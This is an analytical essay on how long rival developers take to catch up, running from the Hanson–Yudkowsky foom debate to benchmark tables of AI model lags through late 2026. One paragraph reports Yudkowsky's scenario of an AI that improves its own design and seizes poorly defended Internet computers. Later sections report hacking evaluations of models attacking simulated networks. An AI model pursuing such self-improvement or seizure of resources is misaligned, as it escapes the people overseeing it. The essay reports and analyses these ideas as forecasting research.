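Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were already disputing in 2008 how much leaks would matter in an AI race. They disagreed about whether one AI project might improve its own system so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), published by Yudkowsky's institute, collects their blog posts from late 2008 and some later material.

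Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. It sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. The team had a long lead in what was largely a software project, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern tools would have saved it, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate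 across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then lists what widens or narrows the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Leaks narrow it because competitors copy the best design, and shared standards make leaks easier to understand and use. Trade also narrows it, since firms that buy parts from one another share in the winner's gains. Firms that own stakes in each other have less reason to keep secrets. The gap widens when earlier wins help a firm win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson thinks farming and industry produced much less lopsided results than the origin of life did, mainly because information had come to leak more easily, and he expects this to continue.

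Firms sometimes exchange secrets with direct competitors. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills and asked whether they traded know-how about their production processes. The four largest firms all did, including two that did major development work of their own. They presumably expected something useful in return, and a firm with a decisive secret would have less reason to trade.

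Hanson also expects a smaller gap between the best and second-best competitors when there are more competitors. Bostrom agrees in an endnote but adds that the expected gap shrinks very slowly if finishing times follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is one year, the expected gap between the first two finishers is about 14 months with two teams, 8 months with five, 6 months with ten and 4 months with a hundred, so most of the narrowing comes from the first few extra teams.

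Yudkowsky accepts every factor on Hanson's list, including that leaks hold leaders back, but argues that other factors can outweigh them. The most important is what he calls recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He believes that recursivity, along with differences in basic design and the advantage of earlier wins, explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Better software made Engelbart's engineers more productive but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI system that improved its own design would be improving the designer itself.

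He also doubts that AI projects would share as freely as Engelbart did. Scientists with similar values lose little by giving away an invention like the mouse, but projects with different goals have reason to keep their work secret if they expect the first to finish to take everything. Copying the leader's design may not be enough to catch up either. Several people can use the same design, but an AI system that seized the poorly defended computers on the Internet could then defend them against other AI systems.

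Hanson added many of these points to his list. But he was not sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see why AI systems should gain more from earlier wins than human teams with good tools would.

The evidence on leaks favours Hanson as long as people are doing most of the development. Mansfield's firms could not keep secret how a new product worked for much more than a year. Engelbart's team was years ahead with its ideas but lacked the money and the many small improvements needed to profit from them. GCHQ is a partial exception, since it kept its discoveries from academics for years, but public-key cryptography depended on a few crucial ideas, and Hanson expects larger gaps in such cases.

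None of this evidence tests Yudkowsky's main claim, because in every case people were inventing at human speed. If an AI system could complete its takeoff in a few weeks, a leak that took a year would come too late to help its rivals catch up.

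## Generative AI from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-R1

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures or other material on request. Their development from 2020 gave forecasters a dated record of a race between AI developers, which Bostrom had lacked. The American company OpenAI led the race for most of the next five years, and its nearest rivals took between about two months and a year to match its most important releases. As with the hydrogen bomb, the length of each lag depends on what counts as a match. It also depends on whether the lag is measured from when a developer finishes a model or from when the public first sees it.

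### GPT-3

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next and can then write text. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2020. Its design was much like its predecessor GPT-2's, but it had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of 1.5 billion, which made it far more capable.

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier examined how other developers obtained models similar to GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters at every step and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Drawing on public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, he wrote case studies of nine models, seven of which met this definition. He counted a model as a replication if it had the same design as the original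 and scored within 2% of it on the same benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

Cottier gives two main lags behind GPT-3. DeepMind, a British laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but didn't announce it until December 2021. Meta, the owner of Facebook, matched GPT-3 with OPT-175B after 23 months and shared the model with outside researchers. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI held back its paper for four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind held back its own for nine. His dates and estimates therefore give several possible measures of the lag.

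| From | To | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 published | Gopher trained | 7 |
| GPT-3 paper could have been ready | Gopher trained | 11 |
| GPT-3 paper could have been ready | Gopher paper could have been ready | 13 |
| GPT-3 published | Gopher published | 18 |
| GPT-3 published | OPT-175B published | 23 |

The 7-month figure is a good measure of how fast a strong rival responded to a public success. The 11-month figure is a better measure of how long only OpenAI had the capability, but it is a minimum, because OpenAI must have trained GPT-3 before writing the paper. Outsiders would have seen a longer lead over DeepMind than either figure. But they would have seen another competitor before Gopher, since Cottier dates the earliest of the other GPT-3-like models to May 2021, a year after GPT-3.

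The obstacles rivals faced depended on their resources. Rethink Priorities found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3. But they had not realised how useful one would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow, until OpenAI demonstrated it. The Soviet government had similarly not realised how useful an atomic bomb would be before Hiroshima, but it also lacked the factories to build one. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

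For everyone else, the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, and the second was a shortage of people who knew how to train models this large. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and that Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B. Better chips explain part of the drop in cost, and published methods and free software made the work easier. Money and skill could partly replace each other. A developer with about $2 million for computing would have needed staff and machines that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience might have been enough.

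Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3 did the most to speed up its rivals, more than donated computing power or free software for training large models. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, probably saved about a month by copying GPT-3's published training settings, but it lost around two months because nobody had released suitable training code. Its attempt to replicate GPT-3 had still not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

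OPT-175B barely counts as a match for GPT-3, because it scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks and researchers had to apply to Meta for the full model. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model that was uncontroversially better. The dates are much more certain than the explanations, since his cost estimates are often uncertain by a factor of ten and he warns against generalising from a few language models.

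### Image generation

The lag was shorter for image generation. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, on 6 April 2022. Google described the first rival, Imagen, within seven weeks and reported that people preferred its pictures in side-by-side comparisons, but did not release it. On 22 August, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the first rival that the public could download and run on a good home computer.

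Although DALL-E 2 came first, many users had access to Stable Diffusion sooner. OpenAI admitted people to DALL-E 2 from a waiting list until late September, a month after Stable Diffusion became freely available.

These lags are less certain than those for language models, because the evidence that the systems were equally good comes mostly from their developers' own tests and users' impressions. Still, the short interval fits Cottier's finding that computing costs were the main obstacle for smaller developers. Stable Diffusion had about a billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so a start-up could afford to train it. Rethink Priorities had listed DALL-E as a good subject for a similar study and Stability AI as a newcomer that could plausibly catch up in some fields.

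### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The best measure of its lead is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Claude 3 Opus, from the American company Anthropic, overtook it in February 2024. Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February, a lag of 352 days.

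Claude 3 Opus scored only slightly higher than GPT-4, with 126.8 against 125.6 in an October 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index. A later edition gives GPT-4 an error range of 118.6 to 130.4, about ten times as wide as the difference between the two models. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored 122.1, lower than the version it replaced. So Anthropic may not have passed GPT-4 in February 2024, though it had very probably caught up.

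The same uncertainty makes it hard to rule out an earlier match. Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, scored 119.9, low but within the later error range for GPT-4. Counting it as a match would reduce the lag to four months. That seems too generous, because the best estimate puts Claude 2 nearly six points behind GPT-4, so twelve months remains the most reasonable figure.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, took slightly longer. Epoch AI counts the Chinese company DeepSeek as having caught up after about 14 months, when it released DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. The model scored 125.3, slightly below GPT-4, but Epoch counts scores as matching if the difference isn't statistically significant. DeepSeek caught up about ten weeks after Anthropic, the first rival to match GPT-4. With GPT-3, the gap between the first rival, DeepMind, and the first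 open-weight rival, Meta, had been 16 months.

Both GPT-4 lags start from the release date, but OpenAI had the model well before that. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, which puts the end of training in early August 2022. For those seven months OpenAI had a lead that outsiders could not measure, and most competitors had no public success to encourage them.

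The time between two finished models is the time between their releases, plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. OpenAI waited 218 days after training to release GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus came out 352 days later. If Anthropic waited as long as OpenAI, the lead was still nearly twelve months. If it waited two months, the lead was almost 17 months. Release dates therefore understate a lead only when the leader waits longer than the follower. DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, longer than OpenAI held back GPT-3, so the publication dates made OpenAI's lead over DeepMind look longer than it was.

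A delay can come from safety testing, which is one of the uses Bostrom saw for a lead. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that longer testing explains why the closed laboratories' recent leads look shorter. For the Anthropic model Mythos, they estimate a delay of 114 days before the release of Fable in June 2026, assuming that training ended in mid-February, which is about half of GPT-4's delay. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but they suggest that corrections for unreleased models should be measured in months.

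### Reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1

Unlike an ordinary language model, which starts writing its answer at once, a reasoning model first works through the problem at length in writing, where it can try an approach, check the result and start again. Developers train it largely on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the patterns of reasoning that lead to correct answers. It can also do better on a hard problem by using more computing power while it answers, which gave developers a way to improve results besides building larger models.

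OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Cloutier and colleagues note that by the middle of that year every major laboratory was already publishing research on using more computing power when a model answers. Google released a first version of its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, and let anyone download it. In the October 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 138.0 and o1-preview scored 134.6. Before R1, open-weight models had been far behind on the problems where reasoning helped most. Epoch AI found that the best of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, trailed the full version of o1 by 20 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions and by 29 on difficult mathematics.

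R1 attracted attention for both its quality and who had built it. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* described its reasoning as "somewhat comparable" to o1's, although DeepSeek reportedly had only 100 to 150 engineers. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4. Share prices fell sharply on the news and then recovered. Cloutier and colleagues say, with some exaggeration, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

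They also give a lag twice as long, 8.5 months, which starts on the same day in September 2024 but ends on 28 May 2025, when DeepSeek released an improved version of R1, R1-0528. They combined models' scores on a selection of benchmarks from that period, including competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions. The original R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on this combined measure, and only the May version closed the gap.

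The two lags differ partly because Epoch and SemiAnalysis chose different tests. A model can match another across many benchmarks and still trail it on a few difficult ones. The lag also depends on which version of o1 is used for comparison. OpenAI released the full o1 to ChatGPT users on 5 December 2024, and the version it gave developers on 17 December scored about six points higher than o1-preview on Epoch's index. R1 beat o1-preview but not the full model. If SemiAnalysis measured R1 against the full o1, its lag should be counted from 5 December, which would shorten it from 8.5 months to 5.7.

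| OpenAI model | Rival | Basis for the match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | One point lower on the ECI | 1.3 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | Higher on the ECI | 4.3 |
| o1-preview | R1-0528 | SemiAnalysis's combined score | 8.5 |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Higher on the ECI | 3.6 |
| o1 | R1-0528 | About one point lower on the ECI | 5.7 |

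Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched the overall score of OpenAI's o1-preview without being a reasoning model. Its score of 133.6 is so close that the two would probably tie under the rule Epoch used to count DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4. Because Claude did not use the new technique, the time OpenAI was alone with it is better measured to Google's first version or to R1, which gives three to four months.

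The four-month figure is therefore reasonable for o1-preview, but in January DeepSeek had only caught up with where OpenAI was in September. By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had released the full o1 and, on 20 December, announced its successor, o3. When o3 was released to the public in April 2025, it scored 144.2, about six points more than R1. A follower can match a particular model in four months and still be at least four months behind the leader.

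### Whether the lags shortened

Leads shortened unevenly in these years, though people often describe a steady narrowing. GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year and o1-preview for a few months. Between them came Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic first released in June 2024. Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B as level with it only a month later.

| Leading model | First rival | Lag in months | First open-weight rival | Lag in months |
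|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher | 7 | OPT-175B | 23 |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Imagen | 1.5 | Stable Diffusion | 4.5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 12 | DeepSeek-V2 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | Llama 3.1 405B | 1 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |

The lag to the first rival went up and down. GPT-4's lead was longer than GPT-3's by the usual count, and the shortest lead among the language models came before o1-preview. The case for a decline is stronger among open-weight developers, whose lags behind the three OpenAI language models fell from 23 months to 14 and then 4. But three different numbers in random order have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not fit the pattern.

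Cloutier and colleagues claim a more regular trend, in which open-weight developers take half as long in each era to match its first closed model. They give 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 for the era of AI agents that followed, which implies about 17 months for the era before reasoning models. The result depends on which models they compare, and a different starting model for the earliest era would remove most of the first halving. They start with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which on their tests no open-weight model matched until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. On Epoch's index, a smaller Llama model had already passed a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that April. Their results also show DeepSeek matching GPT-4o, another OpenAI model from that era, in a little over seven months.

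*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and finds that the open-weight lag peaked at a different time. The lag reached nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and later fell to between two and three and a half months. On Epoch's index, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3 was already more than five points ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

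Epoch AI found that Chinese developers had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. DeepSeek-R1's lag behind o1-preview was close to the minimum, and DeepSeek-V2's lag behind GPT-4 was close to the maximum. The average is probably a better starting point for a forecast than either extreme.

The time a model spends in first place has clearly become shorter. The Decoder reports that the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it, with a median stay of about seven weeks. These figures measure how long a model stays first, not how long rival developers take to catch up. A model can lose first place to a better one from its own developer, so frequent changes can reflect more frequent releases as well as closer rivals.

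A lead can also become much shorter in time while shrinking little in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At those rates, GPT-4's twelve-month lead corresponds to about six points and o1-preview's four-month lead to about five. Between the two releases, OpenAI's lead therefore fell by almost two-thirds in time but by perhaps a sixth in points. The conversion is rough, because a point on the index need not have the same practical value at every level.

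## Gaps between AI developers in 2026

In late 2026, a new leading AI model usually had a rival of similar strength within about three months. The best open-weight model was also about three months behind on one broad index, and further behind on several harder tests. Individual models held first place for weeks, but OpenAI twice held it for more than six months across its models. The size of the gap is a separate measure from how long a developer stays first, since a rival can stay three months behind for years without taking first place.

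### The nearest rival

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined index, which was a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing on 3 September, 67 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

The lag is much shorter if a tie counts as catching up. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 19 days after Astra, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the two models shared first place. Epoch AI has since adopted a scoring method that estimates the probability that one model is better than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, which is too low to rule out a tie, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic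 released two days before Astra. Anthropic therefore went from clearly behind to roughly level in under three weeks. Nobody could have trained a model in response to Astra in that time, so this lag, like the 23 days between Gagarin's flight and Shepard's, shows how close together two separate projects finished.

Earlier leads on the index were of similar length. The table shows how long another company took to outscore each of five earlier leaders, based on release dates and scores from Epoch AI. It also includes Astra.

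| Leading model | First higher score by another company | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 67 |

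The median gap is about two months. Some of these rivals had probably caught up earlier, because the scores are much less precise than the dates. For example, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but each model's error range was about ten points wide.

The gap between developers can look different when measured on a single skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of these tests, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it by May, which put OpenAI at most about a month behind on this test.

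But GPT-5.5 had not caught up with Mythos Preview at every kind of hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both models for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On a collection of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 led 71% to 66%.

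Models that pass the same long test can still differ in quality. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers results that AISI published on 1 December for Zero Energy, a harder simulated network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. A fault in the simulated router made the attack easier than AISI had intended. The report names no other company's models, so it can't be used to measure any lag between OpenAI and its rivals.

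### How long a company stays first

The median model stayed first on the ECI for about seven weeks, but in many of the 17 changes of top model between February 2024 and June 2026, a company replaced its own model. Based on dates from Epoch AI, companies stayed first for much longer than individual models did.

| Company | Took first place | With | Held it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 days |
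| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 200 days |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 days |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 216 days |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70 days |
| Google | 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 days |

OpenAI regained first place on 5 March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro. In the eighteen months before that, it had led for 486 days and Google for 53. OpenAI was first about 90% of the time, though people usually described the race as one in which the lead kept changing.

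A company that keeps releasing better models can stay first for much longer than any rival takes to match one of them. OpenAI's longest run in first place lasted just over seven months, but this does not mean that its rivals were seven months behind. Grok 4 reached o3's level in less than three months. Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, and Google needed another three and a half months to pass GPT-5.

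Small scoring changes can split one long lead into several shorter ones. In its October 2025 edition, Epoch AI scored the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 146.1, two points above o3. By those scores, Google passed o3 on 5 June 2025, in the middle of OpenAI's seven-month lead. The later edition puts o3 half a point ahead. OpenAI's dominance over the whole period is therefore more certain than how long any one lead lasted.

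### How far behind open-weight models are

The newest measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones dates from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an Artificial Analysis index with a constant scale. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's developer published its weights.

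The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Chinese open-weight developers were therefore about three months ahead of American ones.

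A model's lag is shortest on release day and grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when it came out around the end of July. If no better open-weight model had come out before K3.1 Pro, the lag would have climbed to about 190 days before dropping to 64, and would have averaged more than 140 days between the two releases. Other developers did release models in those months, so the real average was probably lower, but it was still higher than the release-day figures.

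Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in a period. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date. To test for significance, Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores. The leading model is significantly better if the open-weight model outscores it in fewer than 5% of the resamples. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average lag was four months.

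The 5% rule favors the follower, since it can count a model as caught up when it is probably still behind. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score raises the average to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, then the leading closed model, had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so by the stricter rule K2.6 was five months behind on release and more than six by 28 May.

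The gap in points supports the stricter figure of six months. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, and the best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap equals nearly seven months of progress. Four months is a good estimate of how long ago the two groups were statistically hard to tell apart, but six is a better estimate of how long ago closed models were really at the same level.

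Epoch AI's headline figure for January 2023 to October 2025 was an average lag of three months. Its more detailed account put the lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3. It calculated the average differently, by measuring the time between one group and the other reaching each score that both achieved, and it used the generous rule for ties.

Lags in particular skills are often longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate for hacking was four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

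### One model on several tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. Several organisations tested it against closed models that summer, and their results show how much the lag behind those models depends on the test.

| Test | Closed model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own view of its coding ability | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
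| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, work by AI agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, all skills | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

The developer's own claim gives the shortest lag, and the longest comes from a test in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as models four months older at all levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, a long attack, it used slightly fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than any other model to reach step 7, but stalled after step 11. AISI considers the long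 attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or cannot sustain a long plan. AISI also says it did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it may slightly overstate their lag.

The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or on similar tasks. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag by nearly half.

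Part of that difference could come from how evaluators run the tests. To keep private questions secret, they often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. CAISI ruled this out for GLM-5.2 by running the model on its own servers and reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks.

CAISI still found a large gap on PortBench, a test it wrote and has kept private. The model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, they scored 75% and 81%. Gaps in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%, but the gap is also larger on the private test when measured in odds. GPT-5.5's odds of passing were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and about five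 times on the private one.

PortBench is also harder, so secrecy is probably not the whole explanation. ExploitBench is public, and GLM-5.2 scored only 21% on it, about half of GPT-5.5's score. By contrast, when CAISI gave five models three sets of high-school competition mathematics, every score was at least 95%, and GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on one set. Those tests were too easy to show how far apart the models are, and their results alone would suggest that there was no lag.

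eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. But GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and in a six-hour test of building attacks it completed 130 tasks while Mythos 5 completed 247. On these tests, Z.ai had closed the gap in finding flaws but was still well behind in exploiting them.

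### Models held back from release

All the indexes compare models that outsiders can test. Closed developers do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety, cost or competition. Epoch AI warns that this may make its estimate of the lag too short.

An unreleased model widens the gap in points as soon as it is counted, but it mainly affects the lag in months later, when open-weight models reach its level. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by April 2026 but limited access to it. Including it on the index would have widened the gap in points but made little difference to that spring's lag, because the best open-weight models were only then reaching the level of closed models from the previous autumn. The lag is measured from when a closed developer first had that level, so the models it has built since don't change it.

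The delay starts to affect the lag once open-weight developers match the model that was held back. Amazon published Ergo's weights 175 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model to score as high. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Fable's release. Including those days, Anthropic had the capability about nine and a half months before Amazon released a model that matched it, instead of under six. Amazon must also have finished Ergo some time before releasing it, and that delay should be subtracted from the total.

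Some open-weight developers have also started to hold models back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled settings. By November, Bogaart and colleagues were describing it as widely available. A lag measured to the public release of the weights therefore includes some time when Z.ai already had the capability. As with closed models, the lag is a better measure of what the public can use than of what a company can build.

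Few outside tests include restricted models, which only approved customers can use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED report, describes an exception from late 2026, when Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested several models on two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder scenario, where a model had to get through one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. These scores show that the restricted model was better, but estimating its lead in months would require knowing when an earlier closed model first did as well as DeepSeek's.

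### Whether the gap is widening

Epoch AI called its four-month figure slightly larger than its earlier figure of three months. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because Epoch AI averaged one figure over days and the other over scores, and four months is well within the earlier range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in points rose from 7 to 8, which is also within the margin of error. The May 2026 figure may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI did not yet have a score for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out in April.

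AISI found that the lag on hacking had narrowed. It was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those released in spring 2026. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months does not mean the lag grew again, because the two organisations count from different days. AISI compares release dates, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October, about two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Counting from the August announcement would put the lag at four to five months, within AISI's range.

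Cloutier and colleagues' claim that the lag halved in each era again depends on which models they compare. Their figure of 4.8 months for the era of AI agents is the time Kimi K2.6 took to match Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open-weight developers took six months to match GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the comparison, the lag fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months in the previous era to six.

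Raschka's release-day figures don't show a steady trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in the summer of 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days that November. The best evidence for a widening gap comes from the same 17 benchmarks that separate public from private tests. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and grew afterwards. But some of those benchmarks have results for few open-weight models, so a missing result can make the lag look longer.

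Together, the measurements do not show that the lag in months has changed since 2024. For the best open-weight models of 2026, a reasonable estimate of the lag is four to seven months on most serious tests, and eight to ten months is plausible for work unlike anything in a public benchmark.

Nobody can measure any of these lags until the follower has caught up. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's October figure puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of roughly March or April, so it does not show whether Z.ai had matched those jumps.

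Claude Fable 5.2 may be another such jump. Its ECI score was above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. It scored 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. An open-weight developer that reaches 368 by about 10 February 2027 will have kept the lag to roughly three months.

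## Why the AI gaps were shorter than the longest precedents

AI developers have caught up with one another much faster than the Soviet Union caught up with the American atomic bomb. The table lists the main lags from longest to shortest, with the event that counted as catching up and the obstacle that probably delayed the follower most. The obstacles are less certain for the AI models, because companies rarely explain why they were late.

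| Capability | What counted as a match | Lag in months | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Publication of the idea outside GCHQ | 75 | Nobody outside had the idea |
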